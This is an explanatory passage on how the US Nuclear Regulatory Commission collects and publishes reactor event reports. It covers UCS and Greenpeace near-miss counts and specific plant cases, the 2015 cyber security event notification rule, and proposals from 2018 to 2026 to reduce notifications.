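The NRC's website lists event notifications and, since around 2010, has had a tool for searching decades of LERs by cause, reactor and date. Its online library, ADAMS, holds hundreds of thousands of documents, including inspection reports and letters from licensees. People can request unpublished records under the Freedom of Information Act. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer, directed UCS's nuclear safety project and wrote its annual reviews of the NRC. He reported in *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2010* (2011) that UCS had often waited months for records it requested this way but received them within weeks in 2010.

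Since the September 2001 attacks, the NRC has withheld most security information. It typically publishes only the cover letter of a security inspection report. At River Bend in Louisiana, the public learned that a security officer had wilfully broken the rules and that the licensee would pay $70,000, but not what the officer had done.

The NRC has withheld safety records as well as the details about guards and gates that are easy to justify keeping secret. According to Greenpeace's *An American Chernobyl* (2006), it withdrew at least 22 volumes of precursor analyses. *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2014* (Lochbaum 2015) found that since October 2004 the agency had also withheld nearly everything licensees sent it about fire protection and emergency planning, even though it expected most of the fire documents to contain nothing sensitive. Some of the withheld documents were requests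 to change a licence or to be excused from a safety rule. The public has a legal right to contest such requests but cannot do so without seeing them.

### Counting special inspections

Lochbaum counted a near miss whenever the NRC sent a team to investigate an event or condition at a reactor. By his account, the agency is likely to send a special inspection team when the chance of core damage rises by a factor of 10. At a factor of 100 it may send a larger "augmented" team, and at 1,000 an incident inspection team. The NRC reported on 14 such inspections in 2010, one by an augmented team and the other 13 by special inspection teams.

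The table combines Lochbaum's figures with event counts from three Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) publications: *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2011* (2012), *UCS's Third Annual Review Finds NRC Still Inconsistent* (2013) and *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2013* (2014). The last row comes from a later UCS summary.

| Year of NRC report | Events | Counted once for each reactor affected |
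|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 14 | 19 |
| 2011 | 15 | 19 |
| 2012 | 14 | 18 |
| 2013 | 10 | 14 |
| 2014 | 9 | 11 |
| 2015 | – | 10 |

UCS used both columns, which are easy to confuse. A single electrical fault that shut down both reactors at Calvert Cliffs in 2014 counts once in the first column and twice in the second. The year can also be misleading, because the 2014 total includes a River Bend case from March 2012.

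Lochbaum thought the decline was probably real, since only five reactors had closed. But he warned that withheld documents and uneven grading of violations might make the improvement "more fabrication than fact".

### Diablo Canyon and Robinson

In February 2008, workers at Diablo Canyon in California changed the gears on motorised valves in the emergency cooling system so that the motors could overcome any pressure likely in an accident. The valves then took longer than the permitted 25 seconds to open. An engineer shortened the distance the valves had to travel, and they passed a new test.

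However, an interlock kept two other pairs of valves shut until the first pair was fully open, and the first pair now stopped short of that position. Staff discovered the fault in October 2009, when the other valves would not open during a test. The reactor had run with it for nearly 18 months. The NRC rated the faulty change and the inadequate testing green, its lowest colour rating. Workers could have opened the valves by hand, which made the violations less serious.

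The most serious case of 2010 began on 28 March, when a high-voltage cable at the Robinson plant in South Carolina short-circuited and caught fire. The breaker that should have cut off its power did not open. The falling voltage slowed a reactor coolant pump, and the reactor shut down. About half the plant's equipment lost power. Some steam drain valves opened, as designed, and the reactor cooled faster than its safety limit of 100°F an hour. The operators did not notice this, and they took more than half an hour to notice that the coolant pump seals had lost their cooling water, which could have led to a leak. Four hours later, they restored power to the circuit without checking whether anyone had repaired the cable, and started a second fire.

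Several of the causes had existed for years. The cable, installed in 1986, did not match the design and had insulation that let fire spread along it. In November 2008, the light that showed whether the breaker had the power to open automatically failed to come on, even with a new bulb. Staff treated this as a minor nuisance. In the training simulator, some valves moved the opposite way from the real ones when power failed.

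### What the NRC caught and what it let pass

Lochbaum concluded that nearly all the cases in 2010 came from known problems that licensees had left uncorrected. NRC staff spent about 6,300 hours a year inspecting each plant but saw only about 5% of its activities. He therefore wanted inspectors to treat each fault they found as a sample, and to make the licensee explain why its own staff had missed it.

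His best example of good inspection is from Browns Ferry, where oil leaked from a high-pressure emergency cooling system during a test in July 2009. The licensee reported that the system might not have worked, then retracted the report after concluding that the leak was too small to affect the valves the oil controlled. The NRC's resident inspectors pointed out that a test lasts minutes, while an accident might require the system to run for hours. The licensee recalculated, found that the oil would run out, and reported the fault again. The manufacturer then recalled the broken part, which other reactors also used.

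At Oconee in South Carolina, pieces of a valve gasket had blocked a pipe at one reactor. The licensee saw no need to test the other two reactors, although the manufacturer had warned that their valves could break up the same way. Inspectors kept asking until the licensee ran the tests, which showed that the pipes at both were blocked too. The NRC issued a yellow finding, its second most serious rating.

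Lochbaum's example of the opposite was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Its licence required one reactor to shut down within 12 hours if more than 13 of its 185 control rods were slow to insert. Testing in January 2010 found 21 slow rods, but the staff paced the tests so that they could repair some slow rods before finding others, which kept the official count from exceeding 13. The tests took over two days, although Lochbaum had done the same job at similar reactors in one 12-hour shift. The NRC's inspectors knew about the pacing, but the agency later issued only a green finding, for the late replacement of defective parts. Lochbaum overstates the case when he compares it with Chernobyl, but his complaint about the pacing is persuasive.

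In 2014, Lochbaum made a similar accusation about Catawba, also in South Carolina. Staff found a bearing in one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators rotated 26 degrees out of position. The licensee told the NRC in writing that the other generator was operable and got permission to exceed the normal 72-hour repair limit. A day after finishing the repair, workers inspected the second generator and found a bearing out of position too. If the licensee had declared both generators inoperable at once, it would have had two hours to fix one or shut down.

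Lochbaum thought the licensee had "played games". That may be too harsh, since the second bearing had moved only 6 degrees and the manufacturer estimated that a generator would keep working until its bearing had moved about 45 degrees. The NRC found no violation. Still, the licensee had just found an unexplained fault in one generator, which was an obvious reason to inspect the other, and it gained time by not inspecting it sooner.

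### Greenpeace's larger count

For the 20th anniversary of the Chernobyl disaster, Greenpeace compiled a list of nearly 200 near misses since 1986 from the NRC's precursor analyses. Eight were "significant" precursors, the most serious class, and another 49 were "important".

*10 Near Misses at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (EcoWatch, 2016) covered Greenpeace's ten-year update. *Nuclear Power* (2011), by the consumer group U.S. PIRG, counted only events in the NRC's most serious category. The totals differ mostly because the groups counted different things.

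| Count | Period | What qualified | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace, 2006 | About 20 years | Precursors | Nearly 200 | 10 |
| Greenpeace, 2016 | About 10 years | Precursors | 166 | 17 |
| U.S. PIRG | 1979–2011 | Significant precursors only | 17 | 0.5 |
| UCS | 2010–2015 | Special inspections, by reactor | 91 | 15 |

UCS's threshold is relative, while Greenpeace's is absolute. Suppose a plant's normal core damage frequency is 2×10⁻⁵ a year. A fault that multiplies this by ten for one day adds about 5×10⁻⁷ to the probability of core damage, which is too little to count as a precursor. A fault that raises the frequency by 50% for a year adds 1×10⁻⁵, which is well above the precursor threshold. Only the first fault would meet Lochbaum's description of a near miss. UCS also counted security inspections, which precursor analysis does not cover.

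The NRC had changed how it counted precursors, so Greenpeace's two totals do not show that the danger grew. Only 10 of the 166 cases in the second count were important precursors.

Greenpeace claimed in 2006 that reactors were as dangerous as they had been 20 years earlier, but seven of the eight significant cases on its list had happened by February 1996, which suggests otherwise. Its criticism of the NRC's ability to predict trouble was stronger, because only one of the eight reactors was already receiving extra attention from the agency.

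### The dispute over "near miss"

In Lydersen's *A 'ripped safety net' at Midwest nuclear plants*, NRC spokesman David McIntyre responded to UCS's review of 2012. He objected to the term and said that none of the incidents had threatened public health or safety. He described special inspections as a way to catch problems early and as evidence that the regulatory process worked.

McIntyre and Lochbaum also disagreed about a leak at Palisades. The plant ran for about a month in 2012 while staff looked for the source, which turned out to be a crack in a control rod drive housing. A leak of that kind requires a shutdown within six hours, but a more lenient limit for leaks of unknown origin applied until staff identified it. McIntyre said the plant was "never operating at a point where we knew they had to shut down". This was correct under the rules, but Lochbaum wanted them changed because they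 give a licensee more time when it knows less about a leak.

The industry's most effective reply concerned the Columbia plant in Washington State, where UCS counted three near misses in 2013. Dobken (2014), writing on the Nuclear Energy Institute's blog, pointed out that two were security inspections that produced no findings and had nothing to do with core damage. The licensee had reported both matters to the NRC itself. The third inspection followed a risk estimate based on an assumption that later proved wrong, and the corrected calculation showed no added risk.

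Lochbaum defended the label as plainer than "accident sequence precursor" and cited a similar definition used by firefighters. The label fits Robinson well but does not fit a security inspection with no findings. UCS would have had a stronger case if it had listed such inspections separately. Three of its nine events in 2014 were about security.

An earlier post on the same blog, NEI Nuclear Notes' *Greenpeace and the Reality of Reactor Safety* (2006), argued that even the corroded head at Davis-Besse had only a 0.6% calculated chance of leading to core damage, so many more things would have had to go wrong first. The post acknowledged that the industry considered 0.6% "huge".

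The probabilities on Greenpeace's two lists add up to about 0.023 for the eight significant cases and about 0.013 for the 49 important ones. The other 140 or so cases, each below 1 in 10,000, could add at most 0.014. By the NRC's figures, these cases together carried roughly a 4 or 5% chance of a core damage accident over two decades. Most of the "nearly 200" cases contributed very little to that total, but it is not negligible.

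The estimates may also be too low. Greenpeace obtained a 2002 NRC memo about 54 precursors with probabilities above 1 in 100,000. Five involved problems that plants' risk studies did not usually include, and these accounted for about 42% of the combined probability.

### What publication adds

There is little evidence that these groups changed NRC policy. McIntyre said the agency looked at everything UCS published and considered any ideas it could use. The NRC also sought UCS's views at public meetings when it reviewed its inspection program in 2013 and 2014. Neither fact shows that UCS's criticism led to any particular change, and the fall in special inspections could have happened without UCS.

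The groups relied on what licensees had reported and inspectors had found, and did not discover hidden faults themselves. Lochbaum relied more on the NRC's inspection reports than on licensee event reports (LERs). If the NRC had published only the licensees' reports, he would have had much less to say about how the agency responded.

His main contribution was to check the regulator's judgement. At Catawba, he could compare the licence, the licensee's letters and the inspection report, and argue that the NRC should have found a violation. If a regulator is the only reader of such reports, it has little reason to publish an argument against itself. He also looked for patterns across a company's plants. Progress Energy owned less than 5% of the country's reactors but had four of the 14 events in 2010. In 2015, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Entergy's plants had three of the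 10 near misses and received 64% of the resulting sanctions, but the NRC analysed each case separately.

Publication also lets campaigners turn a technical count into an alarming headline, as Greenpeace did. But Dobken and others could answer with details of the same cases, and readers could check much of the argument, except where security was involved. This kind of scrutiny requires someone with Lochbaum's experience and the time to read the documents. It is unclear whether anyone now publishes a comparable annual review.

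## Cyber security event reports since 2015

A plant's safety equipment can fail because someone attacks it. In November 2015 the NRC adopted a rule, 10 CFR 73.77, that has required licensees since May 2016 to report cyber attacks on plant computers, including some that did no harm. The NRC modelled its first draft on the older rules for guards, fences and alarms, but the final version treated weaknesses that nobody had exploited quite differently.

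### From fences to computers

The older physical security rule, which FindLaw reproduces, covered any "failure, degradation, or discovered vulnerability" in a plant's security system that could let someone in without permission or without being noticed, even if no one had tried to get in. For example, if an alarm on the perimeter fence stopped working but staff had posted a guard to cover the gap, the licensee only had to record the fault in a security log within 24 hours. If nobody was covering the gap, the licensee had to report the fault to the NRC within an hour and follow up in writing within 60 days.

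The NRC has since written new rules for reporting physical security events. TRTR's *New Physical Security Event Notification and Suspicious Activity Reporting Rule* (2023), a presentation from an association of research reactors, lists deadlines of 15 minutes for an actual or expected attack and one, four or eight hours for other events.

A 2009 rule requires plants to protect their important computers against cyber attack, but it did not require them to report attacks. Plants reported them voluntarily, in response to NRC security advisories. According to the NRC's *Cyber Security Event Notifications* (2015), the notice announcing the final reporting rule, these reports had revealed problems such as vendor software updates that contained malware. But the NRC worried that a voluntary report might arrive late or not at all.

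In its 2011 draft, the NRC classified cyber events, like physical ones, by whether the plant had compensated for the problem. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which sent most of the comments, objected that plants' cyber security plans did not define "compensatory" or "uncompensated". The objection was fair, because it is much less obvious how to compensate for a flaw in software than for a broken alarm, where a plant can post a guard.

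The NRC agreed and sorted events by their effect instead. The most urgent reports now concern attacks that had an "adverse impact" on a plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness functions, and the next most urgent include attacks that could have had one.

This change removed the duty to call the NRC about an unguarded security gap. The draft would have required plants to report within an hour any uncompensated event that "could" allow unauthorised or undetected access to an important system. The industry wanted "could" changed to "would". The NRC defended "could" because it wanted to hear about conditions in which an attack could have occurred, not just confirmed attacks, but it then deleted the requirement because it considered it duplicative. That reason is not very convincing, since nothing else in the final rule requires a call about an open but unused route into a safety computer.

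A better argument for the result is that software flaws are probably far more common than holes in fences, and if plants called about each one, the reports of real attacks could get lost among them.

### The deadlines

The table summarises the rule in force in July 2026, from the eCFR's *Cyber security event notifications*.

| Deadline | What the licensee must report or record | Written report within 60 days of the call |
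|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | A cyber attack that adversely affected a safety, security or emergency preparedness function | Yes |
| 4 hours | A cyber attack that could have had such an effect | Yes |
| 4 hours | A suspected or actual attack by someone with physical or electronic access to the protected systems | Yes |
| 4 hours | Any other event related to the plant's cyber security program that the licensee has reported to another government agency | No |
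| 8 hours | Behaviour, activities or statements suggesting that someone is gathering intelligence for an attack or planning one | No |
| 24 hours | Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, failures and deficiencies in the cyber security program, recorded in the corrective action program without a call | No |

The calls go to the NRC Operations Center, like other event notifications. Licensees write the follow-up reports on the form used for licensee event reports (LERs). In March 2026 the NRC extended the rule to plants licensed under Part 53, its new framework for advanced reactors. For these plants, the only safety functions covered are those in which digital equipment prevents a release of radioactivity above set dose limits.

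The deadlines are short mainly because an attacker could use the same malware against several plants, or banks and power companies, within hours, whereas rust at one plant doesn't spread to another. The NRC wants time to warn other licensees and to inform the Department of Homeland Security, law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so it rejected a suggestion to merge the four- and eight-hour reports into a single 24-hour category. But it agreed to extend the deadline for reporting suspicious activity from four hours to eight.

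Plants must report a cyber attack by an insider within four hours, even if it could not have affected a safety function. Under the NRC's *Cyber Security Event Notifications* (2015), a guide to the rule of the same title, insiders include contractors, vendors and corporate computer staff who never enter the plant but can reach its systems electronically.

The guide's eight-hour examples are more varied. They include a forged access card, a website post announcing an attack, and someone near the plant scanning for wireless networks with a laptop and a directional antenna. A targeted email containing malware also qualifies if the sender then phones the recipient to try to get them to open it.

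Industry commenters wanted the NRC to add words such as "malevolent" to exclude human error. The NRC refused, saying that the consequences mattered, not the intent. But it could not ignore intent completely in a rule about attacks. Under the guide, if an employee connects an unauthorised memory stick to an important computer without transferring malware or allowing unauthorised access, the licensee records the event in its corrective action program. If the plant's security software then detects malware on the computer, the licensee must call the NRC within four hours.

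### When a plant discovers an attack

Commenters also wanted the clock to start only after a licensee had determined that an event was reportable. The NRC rejected this because gathering the necessary information could take hours or days. A licensee must report when it recognises the event, and it can withdraw the report later without harming its security performance indicators.

Nine years later, the NRC did nearly the opposite in its supplement on degraded barriers, letting licensees finish their evaluation before reporting. The difference is partly justified, because a delay of a few days matters more when other plants may be under attack. But it shows that the NRC can ask for a call before the analysis is finished when it thinks the warning is valuable enough.

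The cyber guide leaves some room for judgement. An antivirus alert or a failed device is not always a sign of an attack, so the licensee may first make a preliminary assessment to rule out ordinary mechanical or electrical faults. If it is still unsure as the deadline approaches, the NRC wants it to call.

### Three invented findings

Suppose malware changes a setting in the digital controls of a pump that removes heat from the reactor core, so that the pump would no longer deliver enough water. The licensee must call the NRC within one hour. Under the NRC guide, this applies even if the reactor is shut down and the plant does not require the pump at the time. The ordinary telephone rule for lost safety functions is more lenient on this point. If the event also meets one of the ordinary criteria, the licensee can make a single call for both but should cite the cyber criterion as well.

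Whether a plant must report a blocked attack depends on where the plant stopped it. The guide mainly covers critical digital assets, which are the computers and devices that the protected functions depend on, and the networks that contain them. These networks are either isolated or sit behind a device that lets data flow in only one direction.

An attack's possible effect does not require the licensee to call the NRC if the malware reaches only the company's ordinary office network, or if the controls on a critical asset stop the malware before it exploits the asset. The industry had warned that reporting every piece of malware on less protected networks would be burdensome, so the NRC narrowed its examples of reportable events.

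But if malware runs on a critical asset before security software removes it, the licensee has four hours to call, even if the plant's functions were never affected. One of the guide's examples is an attack that disables the remote control of a vehicle barrier while the barrier is up. The barrier still stops vehicles, but the attack might have come when it was down. The licensee must also report a blocked attack within four hours if an insider started it, and may have to report one within eight hours if it looks like preparation for another.

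If a scan by the licensee's own staff finds a previously unknown flaw in the software that protects a critical asset, and the records show no sign that anyone has exploited it, the licensee must record the flaw in its corrective action program within 24 hours. It does not have to telephone the NRC or send a written report. If the vendor finds the flaw and the plant fixes it immediately, the NRC does not intend this recording requirement to apply.

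The notice and the guide are hard to reconcile on this case. In the notice, the NRC told a commenter that it had revised the guide so that plants would report, within four hours, any event allowing unauthorised access to a critical asset that an attacker could exploit. But the guide's four-hour examples of exposed or vulnerable assets also involve signs of malware, tampering or unauthorised activity. The guide puts an unexploited opening in the 24-hour class, so a licensee following its examples would not call the NRC about one.

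This leaves a gap where a warning might be most useful to other plants. If many plants use the same software, a flaw recorded at one plant also exists at the others. The guide asks a licensee to consider notifying the NRC immediately if it believes a flaw could threaten the whole industry, but this is voluntary. The licensee also has to recognise that other plants might share the problem, and it may know little about their software. In 1978, B&W was much better placed to see what its reactors had in common, and it still did not warn its customers.

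The NRC replaced the security log with the corrective action program at the industry's request, so that licensees could track trends and fix problems in a system they already used. Inspectors can read the records, so the NRC may eventually learn about a weakness, but it can't be sure of learning about it before an attacker finds the same flaw at another plant.

### What the public can see

The NRC generally publishes written reports on cyber events as it does other LERs, but it removes classified and proprietary material and Safeguards Information, a category of sensitive but unclassified security information. In its guide, the NRC tells licensees to put this material only in the detailed narrative, not in the main form or its abstract. In principle, a reader should therefore be able to learn that an event happened and roughly what it affected, even if the NRC withholds the explanation. Weaknesses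 that licensees record but do not report stay in the plant's files.

Some secrecy is clearly necessary, because a detailed public account of an unrepaired software flaw could help an attacker break into every plant that has it. A public account of a corroded pipe, by comparison, helps other engineers and is of little use to an attacker. The NRC can still warn other licensees privately, and it runs a protected website where those with access can read threat bulletins from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. But when reports are secret, outsiders cannot check the NRC's decisions the way Lochbaum checked its handling of Catawba.

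There also seems to be no public count of how often plants have used the rule. The 2015 notice estimates an average of 39.4 hours of work per response but does not give the number of responses the NRC expected. Cyber events have occurred at facilities the NRC regulates, and many of the guide's examples are based on them or on licensees' questions about particular events. As with LERs, a low count would not by itself show that plants were secure.

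### The security proposal of June 2026

On 26 June 2026 the NRC published a proposal to rewrite much of its security regulation, in response to a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens. The proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would revise 10 CFR 73.77 and remove the references to it from the LER form.

For physical security, the proposal would end the written reports that now follow 15-minute and eight-hour notifications. The NRC argues that its staff would come to the site promptly after an attack and document what happened, and that inspectors could follow up the less significant eight-hour events at their next routine security inspection. The first argument is reasonable as far as the NRC's own knowledge goes. But waiting for the next inspection means that a licensee might not have to explain an eight-hour event until an inspector asks. In 2015 the NRC defended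 written reports on cyber events because they provide information that may not be available when the licensee calls, though it did not require them for eight-hour cyber events.

The proposal would also make smaller changes to the reporting rules. It would add thefts of spent fuel from plants to the events that require notification, reduce duplicate reports, and shorten the time some licensees must keep security records. Several of these changes respond to complaints about the 2023 physical security rules, from which companies had requested exemptions.

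The reporting changes are a small part of the proposal, which would also remove the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant and cut tactical drills for security staff from four a year to two. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, almost all of it for the industry. In an NRC (2026) press release, chairman Ho Nieh said the agency was "eliminating unnecessary burden without compromising security". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) said the proposal's clear objective was to save owners money and warned that it would leave plants more vulnerable to attack. That warning applies more obviously to the cuts in guards and drills than to the loss of some written reports.

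The public comment period closed on 27 July. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), as of 1 September the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 12 January 2027. Until a final rule takes effect, licensees must follow the existing reporting requirements.

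## The effort since 2018 to cut notifications

Efforts to reduce what licensees must tell the NRC predate the security proposal of June 2026. On 2 August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the agency to abolish every telephone notification that does not involve a declared emergency. Licensees would still have had to send licensee event reports (LERs), but they could have stopped calling about reactor trips, rusted containments and cooling systems that might not have worked. In 2024 NRC staff drafted a rule that would have granted roughly half of the request. In September 2026 the agency proposed changes to the same notifications as part of a much larger overhaul.

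### The petition and the commissioners' conditions

The industry mainly argued that the calls duplicate what the NRC already learns from its resident inspectors, who work at the plants. This argument has some merit. When Millstone called the NRC about its secondary containment in August 2024, for example, it had also told the resident inspector.

According to a Federal Register notice about the petition (2021), industry commenters differed in how regularly they reviewed other plants' notifications, but generally agreed that losing them would not harm their organisations. This is useful evidence of the notifications' value to other plants, which also have LERs and the industry's own exchanges, but little evidence of their value to the NRC, the states or the public.

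An NRC review board recommended considering the petition in part. In July 2021 the commissioners closed the petition and told the staff to start writing a rule. *Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024), a paper from the agency's acting executive director, describes two conditions the commissioners set. The staff could not pursue changes that would make resident inspectors responsible for gathering, checking and passing on the information that licensees now provide. They also had to stop work if they found that the costs outweighed the benefits, or that the rule would "unacceptably degrade" the NRC's situational awareness (its knowledge of what is happening at the plants).

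The first condition makes the industry's argument harder to use. A resident inspector may well know about a broken cooling system within minutes, but NRC headquarters finds out only if somebody reports it. If the licensee no longer has to report it, the inspector is the obvious person to do so, but the commissioners had ruled out giving inspectors that job.

### Six calls to drop and five to keep

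In November 2022 the NRC published a regulatory basis, a document the agency writes before drafting a rule to explain why the rule is needed. It divided the non-emergency notifications into 11 types and recommended dropping six. It also recommended better guidance for two other types, apparently the notifications of degraded and unanalyzed conditions, which the NRC covered in its 2024 handbook supplement. The agency received 12 comment submissions and changed none of these recommendations.

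Furstenau sent the commissioners a similar draft rule in June 2024. It would have amended only the telephone rule, 10 CFR 50.72. The table shows how it would have affected each notification and whether the same event requires an LER under 10 CFR 50.73.

| What the licensee must now telephone about | Deadline now | 2024 draft | LER required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A departure from the technical specifications to protect the public in an emergency | 1 hour | Keep | Yes |
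| The start of a shutdown that the technical specifications require | 4 hours | Keep | Only if the plant completes the shutdown |
| Emergency cooling water entering the reactor coolant system on a genuine signal, or failing to when it should have | 4 hours | Drop | Yes, if the system started |
| An unplanned trip of a reactor that was sustaining a chain reaction | 4 hours | Keep | Yes |
| A health, safety or environmental matter that leads to a news release or a report to another agency | 4 hours | Drop | No |
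| Serious degradation of the plant or its principal safety barriers | 8 hours | Keep | Yes |
| An unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety | 8 hours | Keep | Yes |
| The unplanned start of certain safety systems on a genuine signal | 8 hours | Drop | Yes |
| An event or condition that could have prevented a safety function | 8 hours | Drop | Yes |
| The transport of a radioactively contaminated person to an outside medical facility | 8 hours | Drop | No |
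| A major loss of the ability to assess an emergency, respond off site or communicate | 8 hours | Drop | No |

A "no" in the last column means that the event does not require an LER by itself, though it might meet another criterion.

The staff chose the six notifications because they considered each one unimportant to safety, not in need of prompt NRC action, or possible to track in some other way. A notification had to meet only one of these tests to be dropped. This matters most for the possible loss of a safety function, which few people would call unimportant to safety, so the case for dropping that call has to rest on the other two tests.

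Some of the deletions would lose very little information. An event that sends emergency cooling water into a running reactor will normally also trip it, and the licensee would still have to call the NRC about the trip within four hours. For the Minnesota trip in March 2025, the licensee cited two criteria. Under the draft it would have cited only one, and the NRC would have heard about the event just as quickly.

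Faults in standby equipment are different because they often cause no trip. In the handbook's example of a faulty flow controller, the 2024 draft would not have required the licensee to call the NRC unless another criterion applied, such as the start of a required shutdown. The NRC might have learned of the fault only from the LER, up to 60 days later.

The draft would also have let licensees submit some of the remaining notifications electronically. One option was an NRC web portal called MAP-X, which would send the information to the headquarters operations officer and to the team that studies operating experience. Electronic submission is probably the least controversial part of the draft, since the NRC would get the same information with less work.

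### Degraded conditions under the 2024 draft

The staff kept the requirements for both a phone call and a licensee event report (LER) for degraded and unanalyzed conditions. Beaver Valley would still have had to call about the hole in its containment liner, and Davis-Besse about its cracked nozzle in 2002 and its diesel generator switches in 2024.

However, the draft would have removed a safeguard against slow evaluations. The 2024 supplement lets a licensee finish evaluating a suspected degraded condition before the reporting clock starts, but the safety function criterion still requires a prompt call if the suspicion leaves a safety system with no operable train. The draft would have deleted that criterion from the telephone rule, so a licensee could have studied a suspected flaw for weeks before having to telephone, provided the reactor stayed within its technical specifications.

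Licensees might have reported some lost safety functions as unanalyzed conditions instead, as Davis-Besse did with its generator switches. But more reporting decisions would then have depended on the phrase "significantly degrades plant safety", which already takes a lot of judgement to apply.

### What headquarters and the public would learn later

Furstenau acknowledged that NRC headquarters and the public would learn about some events later. At present, the operations centre enters each notification in a database, emails the relevant NRC staff and posts the entry on the public website by the next business day. An event that no longer required a call would not go through these steps, and technical staff and managers at headquarters would hear about it only through the agency's other routine channels for operating experience.

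He argued that routine inspections and LERs would keep the NRC sufficiently informed, "consistent with their significance", and that resident inspectors would have no new duties. This meets the commissioners' first condition on paper, but a manager at headquarters who wants to know about a lost safety function the same day would probably ask the resident inspector, who might over time start reporting such events without being asked.

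One NRC employee filed a formal objection in February 2024. The employee made this point about inspectors and added that the staff had not shown how the NRC could make up for the lost awareness without relying on them. The employee also argued that the change conflicted with the agency's own principle of openness and did not fully account for new reactor designs.

Another employee proposed a compromise. The NRC would keep the notifications for emergency cooling, safety system starts and lost safety functions, but consider giving licensees more than eight hours to make them. It would also keep the notification for a major loss of communications or emergency assessment, or at least ask the states how removing it might affect their ability to protect people around a plant.

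The compromise looks better than the draft. If the problem with an eight-hour call is that engineers have not finished their analysis, a deadline of a few days would solve much of it, and the NRC would still hear weeks before an LER. The NRC considered longer deadlines in its analysis. It accepted that licensees would have more time to deal with the condition itself, and that some would find they had nothing to report before they called, rather than calling and later retracting. But it expected only marginal savings, because licensees would still have to write most of the notifications and NRC staff would still have to review them.

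The notification with the strongest case for being kept is the one for a major loss of communications or emergency assessment. Such a loss doesn't cause an accident, but it would make the plant, the state and the NRC less able to respond to one. This criterion doesn't lead to an LER, so the 2024 draft would have removed the only report it produces. The same is true of the news-release item, whose four-hour deadline North Carolina had defended before the 2000 rule.

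The NRC considered requiring an LER instead of the call when a contaminated person is taken to hospital, but did not choose this option for the draft.

The public record would also have lost cases that licensees resolve quickly. If a licensee did not have to call about a problem like the degraded sealant at Millstone Unit 2, and cleared the equipment before the LER was due, it might never file a public report.

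Connecticut and Vermont told the NRC that they may require the notifications it wanted to drop. Of the two states, only Connecticut has an operating plant, Millstone, so the NRC assumed that Millstone would continue to send all of them, either to the agency or to the state. Other states that wanted the information would have had to write their own rules.

### What the calls cost

The savings were modest. The NRC estimated a net benefit of $8.1 million in 2023 dollars over the remaining lives of the operating reactors, or $3.7 million with future savings discounted at 7% a year. A simulation that varied the assumptions gave a 90% range of $1.6 million to $6.1 million for the discounted figure. The number of future notifications was the largest source of uncertainty.

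| Who | Cost of making the change | Later savings or costs |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | $332,000 | Saves $5.1 million |
| Industry | $309,000 | Saves $4.0 million |
| State and local governments | $263,000 | Costs a further $65,000 |

These figures are undiscounted. The NRC expected the reactors to run for a combined 1,431 years, so the industry's operating savings come to about $2,800 per reactor per year. At $143 an hour, the NRC's rate for its own staff, that would pay for about 20 hours of work, far less than the agency expected the 2000 amendments to save.

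The NRC would have saved more than the industry that asked for the change. Its staff process every notification, and some of the savings would have come from a more efficient electronic option, which the agency could introduce without dropping any of the six notifications.

The analysis gave no value to the information that would be lost. The NRC listed "improvement in knowledge" among the things that none of the alternatives would affect, along with public health in an accident. The dollar value of hearing about a broken cooling system seven weeks sooner is hard to estimate, and most such calls lead to nothing. But the savings are so small that one early warning could outweigh them all if it prevented a serious failure at another plant.

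### The September 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to review and overhaul its rules within 18 months (Executive Order 14300). The NRC merged the work on notifications into one of the resulting rulemakings, "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight" (docket NRC-2025-1138). By February 2026 the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed this rulemaking as high priority. The White House office that reviews regulations received the proposal on 17 July (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the NRC made it public on 11 September (Goldberg, 2026).

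Besides reporting, the package covers subjects such as earthquake design, control room staffing and the money set aside for dismantling old plants. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) summarises ten changes, three of which concern reports. The NRC would "update" the requirements for reporting non-emergency events. It would clarify and update the rules on reporting defects and noncompliance, which also apply to companies that supply nuclear components. It would also reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping.

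"Update" could mean several things, but the obvious starting point is the 2024 draft, with its six deletions and electronic option. If the NRC has kept to that draft, licensees will still have to report seriously degraded barriers and unanalyzed conditions by telephone, and the criteria for LERs will stay the same.

The NRC is also under more pressure to cut notifications than it was in 2024. A list of reforms by the Nuclear Energy Institute, posted on the NRC's website, puts "Eliminate Administrative Reporting Requirements" in its top tier. The promise to reduce routine reporting could extend to written reports, although an LER about a seriously degraded barrier is hard to describe as routine.

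One argument for dropping calls has weakened since 2024. Furstenau was counting on normal inspections to keep the NRC informed, but the commissioners have since approved the cut in inspection hours, part of what the law firm Morgan Lewis calls the most substantial revisions to the oversight process since it began. The NRC would still have resident inspectors, but it would get less information from both calls and inspections at about the same time, after justifying the loss of calls partly by pointing to inspections.

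NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the package "maintains strong safety margins while eliminating unnecessary constraints". The public has 30 days from publication in the Federal Register to comment on the whole package. In 2024, NRC staff wanted to allow 60 days for the notification rule alone. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed 14 September as the planned publication date, which would put the deadline in mid-October. Commenters also have to follow a separate licensing proposal with a similar title, which was issued in July and runs to 553 pages, according to Power Magazine.

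The NRC plans to publish the final rule on 31 March 2027, more than eight years after the petition and four months after the executive order's deadline of 23 November 2026. Officials had said in March that they were on target to meet that deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. Until a final rule takes effect, licensees must still make all 11 kinds of call.

### New reactors under Part 53

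New reactors licensed under Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, will have separate reporting rules. The NRC wrote Part 53 to accommodate designs that may not use ordinary water as a coolant. Section 53.1640 is its rule for written reports, the counterpart of 10 CFR 50.73.

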